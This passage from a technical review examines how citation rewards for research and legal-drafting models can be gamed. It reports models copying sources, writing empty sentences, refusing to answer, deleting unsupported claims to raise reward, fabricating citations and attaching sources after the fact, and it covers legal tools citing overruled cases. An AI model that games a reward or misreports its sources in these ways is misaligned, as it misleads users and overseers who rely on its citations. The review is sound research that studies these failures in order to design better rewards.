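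### A weighted term, a gate or a chain of evidence

Some developers leave citations out of the reward. In *O-Researcher*, the OPPO AI Agent Team (2026) told its model to cite every key fact, but the reward consisted of report quality (0.6), tool use (0.2) and formatting (0.2). The quality judge received only the question and the report, so it could not check whether a source supported a claim.

DR Tulu and *DEEPRUBRIC* include citations as one of several weighted terms in the reward. This gives the model credit for every small improvement, even in a poor report, and no single mistake by the judge decides the outcome. But other terms can make up for bad citations. Suppose a memo has 10 claims and 12 citations, and the model invents the only citation for one claim. The citation reward falls by 0.06 for the unsupported claim and about 0.03 for the invented citation label, which lowers *DEEPRUBRIC*'s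 total reward by about 0.019. Meeting one more of seven equally weighted rubric criteria adds 0.071, enough to outweigh three invented citations.

A gate limits this trade by setting a score to zero when the model invents a source. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one in *AgentCPM-Report* when training an 8-billion-parameter model to write single paragraphs. Any invented citation reduced the paragraph's citation score to zero. Otherwise, the score was an F1 that compared the paragraph's citations with those in a reference version by a larger model. This comparison takes little compute, but it penalises the model for citing a good source that the larger model didn't use. The gate also covers only the citation score, so other parts of the reward can still compensate for an invented source. A stricter design would set the whole reward to zero.

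Gates work best on short texts. If a model invents 5% of its citations independently, a paragraph with four citations passes about 81% of the time (0.95^4). A report with 36 citations, about the average for DR Tulu, passes only 16% of the time. In about a quarter of groups of eight such reports, all eight would fail, and a group in which every answer gets the same reward gives GRPO no training signal. A developer could start with a weighted term and add the gate once invented citations become rare.

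A gate also needs a check that is almost never wrong. Looking up a label in a local store meets that standard, but judging support doesn't. At the 13.1% false alarm rate Verma measured for GPT-5.4 with reasoning, a memo with 12 good citations would pass a support gate only about 19% of the time. So it makes sense to use a gate for existence and a weighted term for support. *AgentCPM-Report* does not compare training with and without the gate, and its last training stage, which scores whole reports, has no citation term.

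Citation-aware Rubric Rewards, from January 2026, make credit for a fact depend on its role in the answer. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, trained search agents on artificial questions with short, known answers. Consider the question "Which university did the architect of the tallest building in a certain painter's birthplace attend?" A model first breaks it into four facts:

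- The painter was born in town T.
- Building B is the tallest in T.
- Architect A designed B.
- A attended university U.

A fact earns credit only if the final response names everything the fact refers to, the cited pages fully support it, and it either contains the answer or is linked to it by other supported facts. Suppose the agent names everything, but its sources support only the first and last of the four facts. The agent gets 1/4 for its evidence, because the last fact contains the answer but no supported fact connects the town in the first fact to the architect.

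Only correct answers receive this credit. If s is the agent's evidence score divided by the best score in its group, then

reward = 0.7 + 0.3 × s for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one.

Zhang and colleagues compared this design with training on correct answers alone. The table gives averages over four search benchmarks for their 4-billion-parameter model.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
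| Before reinforcement learning | 30.3% |
| Reward for correct answers only | 28.7% |
| Full citation-aware reward | 36.6% |
| Without the test for naming | 34.3% |
| Without the link to the answer | 31.9% |
| Evidence credit for wrong answers too | 27.1% |

The 30-billion-parameter model also scored 6 points higher than when trained on correct answers alone. Both models could read twice as much text in this test as during training. When they were limited to the same amount as in training, the gains shrank to 5.1 points for the small model and 2.6 for the large one. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight for evidence from 0.3 to 0.5, the small model's average fell to 32.4%.

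Giving wrong answers credit for good citations produced a worse model than ignoring citations, as the last row of the table shows. This is the table's most important result for anyone designing a reward. Zhang and colleagues explain that when few answers in a group are correct, a wrong answer with good evidence can score above the group's average, and training then reinforces it.

The agents also became better at documenting their answers. On questions that all the large models could solve, the one trained with the citation-aware reward supported and linked an average of 5.2 of 10.1 facts, compared with 4.0 for the one trained on correct answers alone, but about half of the facts were still missing from the chain. The large model trained with the citation-aware reward also did better on open-ended reports, scoring 42.0 on DeepResearch Bench, compared with 39.3 after training on correct answers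 alone.

This is the strongest evidence that a citation reward can improve more than citations, but the method needs a known answer and a question that can be divided into separate facts. A legal memo usually has neither. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not transfer directly to open-ended questions with some unstated requirements. A developer could use it for narrow legal questions with agreed answers and hope that the improvements carry over to memos, as they did to research reports.

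### What deleting claims does to the reward

The ordinary formula rewards a model for deleting claims that its citations don't fully support. In the memo of ten claims, seven are fully supported and three are not, which gives an F1 of 0.72 under ALCE's rules. If the model deletes the three claims and their citations, precision, recall and F1 all become 1. With all labels valid, a simplified reward of 0.6 × F1 + 0.4 rises from 0.83 to 1.00.

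Claim 8 said that a landlord must give thirty days' notice in writing, but its source supports only the thirty days. If the client's landlord gave notice by telephone, the central issue is whether notice must be in writing, and the "perfect" memo no longer mentions it.

DR Tulu's actual formula gives a similar result. Claim 8 is partly supported, so it gets an F1 of 0.67, and claims 9 and 10 get 0. The table shows how different edits would change the citation reward if the judge made no mistakes.

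| Version of the memo | Average F1 | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|
| As written | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Good sources found for claims 8 to 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claims 8 to 10 deleted | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Everything deleted except one supported claim | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claims 8 to 10 kept, but without citations | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| As written, plus ten sentences that need no source | 0.88 | 0.93 |

Deleting the claims that lack sources earns the same reward as finding the sources, but takes no research. The formula also rewards filler. A sentence such as "The next issue is the notice period" needs no source, so it gets full marks and raises the average. Removing the citations but keeping the claims does lower the score.

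*DEEPRUBRIC*'s reward for the number of citations doesn't solve the problem. Under its formula, a memo with only one supported claim would still get a citation score of at least 0.89, while the original memo could get at most 0.86.

The rubric has to keep deletion from raising the reward. Deleting claims 8 to 10 raises *DEEPRUBRIC*'s total reward by 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.028, while failing one of seven equally weighted criteria lowers it by 0.071. If the deleted material would have satisfied at most one criterion, deletion raises the reward on average unless the rubric has more than about a 39% chance of including that criterion. Here, deletion raises the reward unless the checklist includes the question of written notice.

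Zhang and colleagues' reward avoids the problem because it divides by the number of facts in the question, even if the answer mentions only a few of them. Doing the same for a memo would require a list of the points it must cover. Writing that list takes legal expertise, which the citation score was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Stored text, judge calls and paywalls

A developer also has to choose which text the judge reads. DR Tulu's judge reads the stored snippets, so it sees the same words as the model, and a dead link can't change the score. Live checks are less stable. When Shao and colleagues repeated 100 Google queries a week apart, on average only 6 of the top 10 results were the same, and even repeats within a short interval shared 7.7 of the 10.

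However, stored text can omit important context. A snippet from a judgment may describe an argument that the court rejects two pages later. The problem is greater if the store contains only summaries. *AgentCPM-Report* used a local collection of about 2.86 million documents, nearly all paper abstracts, with AI-written summaries in place of full web pages. A claim can match such a summary even if the summary misstates the source. A reasonable compromise is to train on stored passages and regularly check a sample of claims against the full documents.

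A model trained on a fixed collection still seems able to work with live search later. *DEEPRUBRIC* trained its model on a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and a collection of scientific papers. With live search, that model averaged 68.3 on three benchmarks, about the same as DR Tulu's 68.2 after 1,900 steps of training with live search. Reinforcement learning took about 750 GPU hours for *DEEPRUBRIC*'s model, compared with 9,700 for DR Tulu.

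Judge calls are a major cost. DR Tulu's formula requires two verdicts for each cited claim, one for recall and one for precision. If each of the roughly 36 citations in an average answer belongs to a separate claim, one answer needs about 72 verdicts, and a training step with 256 answers needs more than 18,000. Developers can reduce the number of calls by sampling claims, or by using the citation reward for only part of the run, as Shao and colleagues did.

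They can also use a cheaper judge. Shao and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini with the small open model Qwen3-8B to write the rubrics and judge the answers. After 1,000 steps, the average score was 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the original set-up and 53.9 before reinforcement learning. The final evaluation should still use a different judge, because a model can learn to produce whatever the training judge scores highly.

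Legal sources are harder to access. *DEEPRUBRIC* graded 71,680 reports during training. Commercial legal databases charge up to $100 per query, so one lookup per report could cost up to about $7.2 million, while *DEEPRUBRIC*'s entire training cost about $1,700. Most developers would therefore need a licensed copy of the database or a collection of freely available cases and statutes.

If the reward treats every source outside a free collection as invalid, the model learns to avoid commentaries and unreported cases even when they are the best authority. A label like *CompareDR*'s "insufficient material" would help here too. The collection also needs official page numbers, because a lawyer can't tell from a snippet label which page to cite.

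A fixed collection of cases can also go out of date. A checker using a collection from early 2022 would give a model full marks for relying on the "undue burden" test, which has since been overruled. The collection would therefore need to include each authority's later history and be updated during training.

None of these systems was trained specifically for legal drafting. They were trained on general, scientific or medical questions, or on artificial search puzzles. *DEEPRUBRIC* warns that its sources may not be adequate for specialised legal research.

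## What models learn when supported citations are rewarded

A reward for supported text can teach a model to copy its sources. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained small models on such a reward, and one nearly stopped writing its own sentences. Copying raised its reward almost to the maximum while its answers got worse. Models also invent sources when a prompt asks for them, and attach sources to claims they wrote from memory, but the evidence that rewards cause either behavior is much weaker.

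### Why copying pays

In Pham and colleagues' experiments, a model receives a question with a few retrieved passages and writes a short answer. The reward R is the share of the answer's sentences that a small support judge, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, classifies as supported by the passages. This is simpler than citation recall because the model writes no citation marks and support can come from any of the passages.

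Pham and colleagues call a sentence copied if at least half of its words belong to word-for-word matches with the passages, each at least five words long. All other sentences are authored. Let ρ be the share of copied sentences in an answer, s_c the share of copied sentences that are supported, and s_a the share of authored sentences that are supported. Then

R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ × (s_c − s_a).

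Copying raises the reward whenever s_c is larger than s_a. Before training, the judge rejected 4.2% of the sentences that the model Qwen3.5-9B copied and 15.3% of those it authored, on a set of factual questions called ASQA. If the model copies 40% of its sentences, the reward is

R = 0.847 + 0.4 × (0.958 − 0.847) ≈ 0.89.

If the model copies all of them, the reward rises to about 0.96, although the model is no better at putting a source into its own words. Pham and colleagues found the same kind of gap for all four models and all four question sets they sampled.

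### What training on the reward did

Pham and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise R, using GRPO and several variations. The table gives the results on ASQA, including the share of supported authored sentences that are "empty", meaning that the judge would accept them from the question alone. Exact match is the share of the known short answers that appear in the model's text.

| Training | Reward | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Exact match |
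|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8% |

With plain GRPO, the answers shrank to about a fifth of their original length and lost much of the information the questions asked for. After training, 81% contained no authored sentence, up from 15% before.

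Llama-3.1-8B learned a different shortcut under the same reward. It copied very little and wrote sentences like "A song was released." and "A film was made." Its reward reached 99.8 while exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. If someone asks when a song came out, any passage about the song supports the statement that it came out. In a legal memo, "The parties signed a lease" would pass a citation check in the same way.

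The usual defence against such shortcuts is a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for departing from how it wrote before training. This penalty held copying at its original level, but answers became shorter and emptier, and refusals more than doubled. The copy penalty also subtracts a small amount from the reward when the model copies words. The amount is set so that, by the formula above, a copied sentence should earn no more than one the model wrote itself. Copying fell sharply, but the model then declined to answer 64.5% of the questions.

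It could do this because the judge usually accepted a refusal as a supported statement. Even if every other answer had earned full marks, the refusals must have averaged about 88% for the overall reward to reach 92.0. Many refusals were wrong, since across all models and datasets, 47.2% of those made after training with the copy penalty were on questions that the passages at least partly answered.

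DPO, which trains a model on pairs of answers in which one has the higher reward, also increased copying. The increase was smaller but still present when Pham and colleagues used only pairs whose two answers copied about equally. Training a model to prefer better-supported text is apparently enough to bring its wording closer to that of its sources.

The plain GRPO result is close to a worst case. The reward had no KL penalty and no term for correct or complete answers, whereas DR Tulu and *DEEPRUBRIC* combine their citation rewards with a content checklist. A model trained on either would lose reward for answering "A song was released." The experiment shows that a support reward alone pushes a model toward such answers, and a developer can't assume that the other terms will always be strong enough to prevent them.

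### Giving credit sentence by sentence

Part of the problem is that GRPO compares whole answers. Suppose one answer has three supported sentences, one of them copied, and another has two supported sentences in the model's own words plus one error. The first answer earns 1 and the second 2/3, so training reinforces the copied sentence and discourages the two supported sentences in the second answer. In answers sampled before training, GRPO would have reinforced copied sentences almost as often (72.0%) as supported, non-empty sentences in the model's own words (75.5%), excluding answers whose reward exactly matched the average.

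Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, changes both the reward and the comparison. It works in three steps:

1. A sentence gets no credit if it is copied, if the judge would accept it from the question alone, or if the passages don't support it.
2. Any other sentence gets a credit of 1 − ln p / ln 0.5, where p is the judge's probability that the passages support it. The credit is 0 at p = 0.5, about 0.58 at p = 0.75, and 1 at p = 1.
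3. The training program compares each sentence's credit with the average for all sentences in the eight answers to the same question, and reinforces only sentences above that average.

In one example, an answer has a copied sentence, an empty one and a good one. Ordinary GRPO gives the whole answer full reward and reinforces all three sentences. Authored-Sentence Credit reinforces the good sentence and discourages the other two. A refusal earns nothing if the judge finds it empty or unsupported.

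This table gives averages for Qwen3.5-9B over five sets of questions, three of which played no part in training.

| | Before training | Ordinary reward with KL penalty | Authored-Sentence Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported authored sentences | 4.7% | 3.9% | 2.9% |
| Supported authored sentences per answer | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Words copied | 28% | 27% | 22% |
| Length in words | 97 | 83 | 109 |
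| Refusals | 4.9% | 23.3% | 0.2% |

Across four models and the same five sets of questions, the method lowered the share of unsupported authored sentences by a median of 38% and raised the number of supported ones by 46%. The model did not copy more, refuse more or write more empty sentences than before in any of the 20 combinations. The ordinary reward averaged 90.6 after this training and 92.7 after training on that reward with a KL penalty, so the models that scored higher on it gave less useful answers.

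Human readers also found fewer unsupported sentences after training. They checked Llama-3.1-8B's answers to 250 everyday questions and judged 33.2% of sentences unsupported before training and 24.8% after. This is a reduction of a quarter, compared with nearly two-fifths under the automatic judge for the same model and dataset. Readers also compared 75 pairs of whole answers and preferred the trained model's answer in 22 and the original's in 12, with the rest tied. Similar comparisons by two language models showed almost no difference in overall quality.

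The method has had little testing so far, on models of at most 9 billion parameters and answers typically about a paragraph long. The copy test looks for matching words, so it counts a close paraphrase as authored rather than copied. The trained models also became too reluctant to refuse. On 181 questions where the original model had rightly said that the passages lacked the answer, the judge mostly preferred that refusal to the trained model's response, which won only 32.3% of the comparisons.

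These models also cited nothing, because the prompt told them not to write citation marks, so the results don't show whether a model would attach each sentence to the right source. Legal drafting would require a further change. Lawyers are supposed to quote the decisive words of a statute or contract exactly, and Authored-Sentence Credit gives no credit for that. A legal version could exempt text in quotation marks, but it would then need a limit on quotation to keep the model from quoting everything.

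### When a prompt asks for sources

Pham and colleagues changed the reward and observed the effect. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* uses less direct evidence because it compares models that developers had already trained. "Reward hacking" means taking shortcuts. The author published the predictions and methods before asking a model any questions.

The study used 900 questions, divided equally among US federal case law, science and medicine. In each field, a third of the questions concerned well-known sources, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. The models answered from memory, without a search tool.

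The main test covered twelve freely downloadable models from three families. Each family has a base model, trained only to predict text, and three versions from successive stages of further training (post-training). Each model answered every question under four prompts. The table gives the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation.

| | Neutral prompt | Prompt asks for at least two citations | Change in points |
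|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

The difference between the two changes is 47.8 points. Base models seldom cite anything, so this does not mean they are more careful. The base model of the OLMo-2 family cited a source in 5.3% of its answers, compared with 76.3% for the final version. Adding three more models reduced the difference to 41.5 points. One of these, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, behaved like a post-trained model, with its rate rising from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations. The rise among post-trained models is therefore a firmer result than the difference between the two changes.

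Longer answers have more room for citations, but length explains only part of the effect. When the author asked for equally long answers without mentioning sources, post-trained models fabricated citations in 45.5% of them, compared with 73.8% when asked for citations. This gap of 28.4 points reflects a later correction for citations that databases had wrongly confirmed as real. Without the correction, the gap is 12.6 points, which is still clear.

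A prompt can also discourage citations. One prompt asked for sources but added that admitting uncertainty was better than citing wrongly. With that prompt, 31.9% of all answers contained a citation, down from 67.7% with the neutral prompt.

A reward could encourage fabrication if the people or models comparing answers favor those with citations but don't look up the sources. To imitate such a rater, the author trained a simple preference model that used the number of citations, their format, and whether the cited authors and journals looked plausible, but not whether the sources existed. The training data came from one family of models, and the test data was 3,600 pairs of answers from another. The preference model chose the post-trained answer over the base model's in 85.8% of those pairs.

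Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the post-trained answer won only 51.6% of the time, counting ties as half. But 856 of those 904 pairs were ties, and the post-trained answer won 38 of the other 48, so the test can't rule out that plausible-looking details also help. The test shows that a rater who counts sources without checking them would favour the models that invent the most, but it doesn't show that any developer used such a rater.

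One of the study's main predictions was that, if rewards cause fabrication, it would rise fastest on questions about obscure sources, where a model is most likely to invent one. The results did not support this. Fabrication on those questions rose from 4.8% of answers for base models to 56.7% for the final versions, but no faster than on questions about well-known sources. With the original twelve models, the test had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. With fifteen models the chance was 83%, and the estimated rise was slightly slower for obscure sources than for well-known ones.

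The timing of the increase also weakens the case against rewards. After supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the odds of fabrication were already 10 times those of the base models. They rose to 17 times after preference training and did not rise further in the last stage. Supervised fine-tuning does not reward answers, so a reward in these models' own training can't directly explain the first and largest increase.

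A simpler explanation is that post-training teaches models to follow instructions, and a model told to cite sources will invent them if it can't look anything up. The paper's answer to the question in its title is "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. Only an experiment that changes the reward during training could distinguish between the two explanations.

The exact rates are also uncertain. In a sample the author checked by hand, about 78% of the citations the automatic judge flagged as fabricated were fabricated, and the judge flagged about 78% of the fabricated ones. Nobody else checked the labels. The study did not test closed commercial models.

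### Citations attached after the fact

A model can cite a real source that supports its claim without having used that source. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the source was among the retrieved documents, supports the claim, and influenced what the model wrote. Suppose a model writes that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. The citation is faithful if the model took the fact from the document. If the model answered from its training and then picked a document that agreed, they call this post-rationalization.

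Some systems are designed to write an answer first and look for sources afterwards. Schreieder and colleagues found this approach in 18% of the surveyed studies that used external evidence. But a model that is given the documents before it writes can do the same. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) traced the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that determine whether it adds a citation, and found that they rely heavily on superficial cues, such as whether the claim and the passage mention the same person or thing.

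Wallat and colleagues tested for this by taking a short phrase from an answer by Command R+, a model built to answer from sources, and adding it to the end of a document that the model had not cited for that phrase. Then they asked the question again. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases when the document came from an unrelated question, and in 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited.

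The claim that up to 57% of citations are unfaithful comes from that second figure, which is the share of tests in which Command R+ cited a document because of text planted in it. The figure covers one model and one kind of document, and counts only answers that repeated the planted phrase, so it does not measure how many of Command R+'s ordinary citations are unfaithful. Even the citations in the test may not be unfaithful, since the planted words were in the document when the model cited it.

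Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test with better controls in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When they added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon, even though the Ledger article was still there.

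They also showed why such tests need a control. In one version, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in its new answer in 79 to 90% of cases, but it did so in 100% of cases without the planted words, so the high rate was not evidence that planting had an effect. For their main measure, they used relevant passages that the model had not cited for the claim, where the rate without planting is zero.

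Khan and Bhuyan then compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it with reinforcement learning, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. All four models received the same passages. The table shows how often the citation moved to the altered passage.

| Questions | Original model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
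| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Reinforcement learning on correct answers produced no detectable improvement. The test could reliably detect only changes of about seven points or more, so a smaller improvement remains possible. The only statistically significant difference was a three-point increase for R-Search on web pages. The agents had learned to run their own searches over several steps, which they couldn't do in the test, so their citations might differ in normal use.

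None of the agents had received a reward for citations. The comparison therefore shows that more accurate answers don't automatically bring more faithful citations, but it doesn't show how rewarding supported citations would affect faithfulness. Such a reward would give the model no direct reason to use the sources it cites, because the reward would be the same whether or not the model used them.

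### Why a support score can't detect this

If one model reads in a document that Berlin is Germany's capital, and another recalls it from training and then finds the same document to cite, both produce the same sentence with the same citation. Even a perfectly accurate judge of whether the document supports the sentence must give both the same verdict. To distinguish the two cases, someone has to change the document and see whether the answer changes.

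Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether models used the passages they retrieved. They replaced a fact, usually a date, with a false one in every retrieved passage and asked the question again. A model that gave the false fact had used the passages, while one that repeated the original fact had answered from memory. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test this way came from memory. The four larger models still attached a citation to 89 to 100% of their claims from memory, about the same share as for claims taken from the passages.

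The rate rose with the size of the change. With Qwen2.5-7B, it was 4.6% when the researchers moved a date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. In some of these cases, the model may therefore have read the source and sensibly rejected an absurd date. In about a quarter of all its tests, Qwen2.5-14B gave the altered date but added that the source appeared to be wrong.

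Abbas and colleagues also ran entailment models on these answers, and the support scores identified claims from memory no better than chance. They attribute this to the nature of support checking and not to weak checkers, because a model that answers from memory will choose a source that agrees with it. That argument holds for ordinary answers, but their experiment doesn't demonstrate it, and the result looks much more like the fault of a weak checker. The researchers had removed the original date from every passage, so each claim from memory contradicted the passage it cited, and a good checker should have scored it low. The main checker gave those claims a higher average score (0.33) than claims that did come from the passages (0.21).

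How a model came to cite a source may not matter to a reader who opens the source and finds the claim there. Lawyers also often know a rule before they look up the authority for it. How the model came to cite the source matters more to readers who treat the citation as a record of where the claim came from, or who don't open the source. Wallat and colleagues are particularly concerned about law and medicine, where the documents are complex and even a careful reader may struggle to judge whether a source supports a claim.

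Whether a model reads its sources or answers from memory also matters when the sources change. Suppose the legislature extends the two-year limit in Statute C to three years, and a law firm adds the new text to its collection. A model that reads its sources will now give the limit as three years, but one that answers from memory may still give it as two and cite the amended statute. A good support judge would catch that mistake. Before the amendment, though, both models gave the right answer with the right citation, so the firm could not have used any citation score to tell which one to trust.

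### How much a better checker would fix

Fabricated citations result mostly from weak checkers and crude rewards, which a well-designed score would avoid. A grader that looks up every source removes any advantage a model gains by inventing sources, as DR Tulu's check of citation labels does. Better judges would also reduce false refusals, since "the passages do not contain the answer" is an unsupported statement when they do contain it.

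A better judge would not remove the incentive to copy. People who labelled 131,087 sentences in one of Pham and colleagues' datasets found errors in 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of authored ones, so the gap is real and not a quirk of the software. With a perfect judge, s_c would be close to 1 and the reward would be roughly

R = s_a + ρ × (1 − s_a).

When supported citations are rewarded, a model that makes any mistakes in its own words can earn more reward by copying the passages it cites. A perfect judge would also accept a vague sentence such as "A song was released", because the passages do support it.

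Better rewards can help with both problems. Authored-Sentence Credit used the same judge as the ordinary reward, so its gains came entirely from the changes to the reward and the comparison. This is the best evidence that crude rewards are to blame. But it worked by checking whether the model wrote the sentence itself and whether the sentence adds anything to the question, neither of which concerns support. This implies that support alone was the wrong target, even if a developer calls the result a better citation score.

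Faithfulness needs a different test, because a judge can't determine it from the finished text. Khan and Bhuyan suggest running their planting test during training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows the planted words. This would take little compute and require no judge. They have not yet trained a model this way, and a model could learn to avoid the penalty without becoming more faithful. In their experiments the planted words always came at the end of a passage, so the model could learn to ignore the last few words of every passage.

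## What a fully supported document can still get wrong

Even if every citation in a legal memo or research report is real, and a careful reader agrees that each source supports its claim, the document can still rely on sources that carry no weight, leave out sources that would change the answer, or reach a conclusion that doesn't follow. It would still get full marks if the score measured only whether the sources exist and support the claims.

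### Real cases without authority

Before their main evaluation in 2024, Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI when the undue burden test applies in abortion cases. The tool answered as if the test were still in force and linked to *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, a real case that no court had overturned. But the answer relied on that case's description of an older case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A support judge that compared the answer with that description would probably pass the citation, because the description includes the undue burden test.

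A lawyer may still reject a document whose sources support every claim, because legal sources also need authority. A court must follow binding authority, but it can consider persuasive authority and decide differently. Whether a decision is binding or persuasive depends on which court is hearing the case. A federal trial court in California must follow the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for its region, but it can disagree with an appeals court elsewhere.

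The only part of a decision that binds later courts is its holding, the point the court had to settle to decide the case. Suppose the court in Case A holds that home tenants must get thirty days' notice, then remarks that shop tenants would probably need sixty. A memo that cites Case A for the sixty days accurately reports what the court wrote, but no court has to follow that remark.

Magesh and colleagues describe several Lexis+ AI answers that contained errors about legal authority. The last column of the table is an estimate based on their descriptions.

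| Answer and cited case | What was wrong | Would a check of the cited passage catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The undue burden test applies to abortion restrictions (*Reynolds*) | The Supreme Court had overruled the case that set the test | Probably not |
| Police may search a car for a driver's missing identification (*People v. Lopez*) | The court in *Lopez* overruled the case that allowed this | Only if the passage includes the overruling |
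| Unauthorised camping on Missouri state land is a crime (*Byrd v. State*) | The court in *Byrd* struck that law down | Only if the passage includes the ruling |
| Courts in the Eleventh Circuit disagree on a standard for retaliation claims (*Lapham v. Walgreen* and two lower-court rulings) | *Lapham* is the most recent controlling case, and the others are older and from lower courts | Probably not |

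For *Lopez* and *Byrd*, the verdict depends on how much text the judge reads, because a court usually describes a rule before rejecting it. The *Lapham* answer gives both sides, which would be good in most research reports, but it fails because one side consists of rulings that no longer matter.

Lawyers check whether a decision is still good law with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated it. The best-known US citators are Shepard's, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's KeyCite. Looking up every cited case in a citator would not have caught the *Reynolds* error. *Reynolds* had a positive Shepard's symbol in the tool's list of sources, since the case that had lost its authority was *Casey*. A checker would have to notice that the rule comes from *Casey* and look that case up instead. Citator warnings can also be false alarms. A red flag in KeyCite means that a case is no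 longer good law on at least one point, which may not be the point the memo relies on.

Filtering out citations to flagged cases can make errors harder to find. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's tool stated rules from overruled cases without citing them. One answer included an exception from a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that issue. The sentence had no citation, although the decision appeared in the search results below the answer. The researchers suspect that the tool adds citations after writing the text and suppresses those with a red flag. If so, the filter left the mistake in the answer and removed the citation that would have led a lawyer to it.

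Magesh and colleagues count reliance on inapplicable legal authority as a hallucination, whereas computer scientists usually call an answer grounded if it is supported by the documents the model received, whatever their quality. Inapplicable authority contributed to 38% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations, 34% of Ask Practical Law AI's and 23% of Westlaw's. Many of these answers had other faults too, so checking only whether the sources supported them would have caught some, but probably far from all.

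The researchers graded by hand partly because the reason for an error often lay outside the cited document. Verma also acknowledges that a yes-or-no test of support doesn't show whether an authority is binding, how closely its facts match, or how later courts treated it. In a small additional test, Verma replaced a correct citation with a case that the cited opinion criticises or distinguishes. Distinguishing a case means explaining that it doesn't apply because its facts or legal setting differ.

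Models caught 71 to 100% of the swaps to distinguished cases and 68 to 95% of the swaps to criticised ones. Verma suggests that such errors may be harder to detect than wrong page numbers, but these rates are higher than those for wrong pages in court opinions. The sets had at most 37 examples each, and some models flagged nearly everything. GPT-4o rejected about three-quarters of the good citations, while Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected none and still caught 91% and 81% of the two kinds of swap. The best models therefore seem able to catch most swaps to related cases, although the test did not cover whether any of the cases was still good law.

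Scientific sources also differ in weight, though science has no hierarchy of courts. A claim that cites a retracted paper passes a support check because the paper still contains the withdrawn finding. So does a claim that rests on a small early trial, even if larger trials have since contradicted it. A court overrules a case on a particular date, but a scientific result more often loses its standing gradually, over several papers, with no official record of the change.

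Authors can also make a source look more authoritative than it is. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) studied papers about a muscle disease and found 17 citations that presented conference abstracts as full papers. An abstract can state a result without the methods and data readers need to judge it.

There is little evidence on how well AI tools choose among research sources. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) rated Google's and OpenAI's Deep Research tools below average at finding the more valuable works for academic surveys, though it did not find a high rate of misinformation. It covered only a few reports, and both companies update these tools often. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (2025) cites earlier research that found commercial and geographic biases in the sources AI search engines use. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026)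 addresses a newer concern, that AI search engines may cite pages written by AI. Such a page can match a claim word for word without adding any evidence for it.

### What the document leaves out

Citation recall can't reveal an omission, because it averages only over the claims a document makes. If a memo makes ten claims and supports them all, its recall is 1 whether the question called for ten points or fifteen. Detecting the gap takes a different fraction,

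coverage = necessary points made / necessary points,

which would be 10/15, or 0.67, if five points were missing.

In court, some omissions are a breach of professional duty. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 3.3(a)(2) forbids a lawyer to knowingly withhold controlling authority that is "directly adverse to the position of the client" if the opposing lawyer hasn't cited it. ABA Journal's *Lawyers have a duty to disclose adverse legal authority* (2019) explains that the lawyer may still argue the decision is wrong or doesn't apply. The rule exists because judges need an accurate account of the law, even when one side has missed a case.

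The duty to disclose adverse authority covers only authority that the lawyer knows about, so a lawyer who files an AI draft and never learns of the adverse case doesn't break this rule. An ethics specialist quoted in the ABA Journal treats awareness of such cases as a matter of competence, a separate duty. Some violations are easier to prove, as in *State v. Tyler*, a 2001 Alaska case in which the defence lawyer failed to cite a leading decision in which he had himself been the lawyer.

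Lawyers can't safely omit a case just because they think they can distinguish it. *The FBA Ethics Minute*, from the Federal Bar Association, describes lawyers who left out an appellate decision for that reason. The judge rejected the excuse, and their firm paid part of the settlement.

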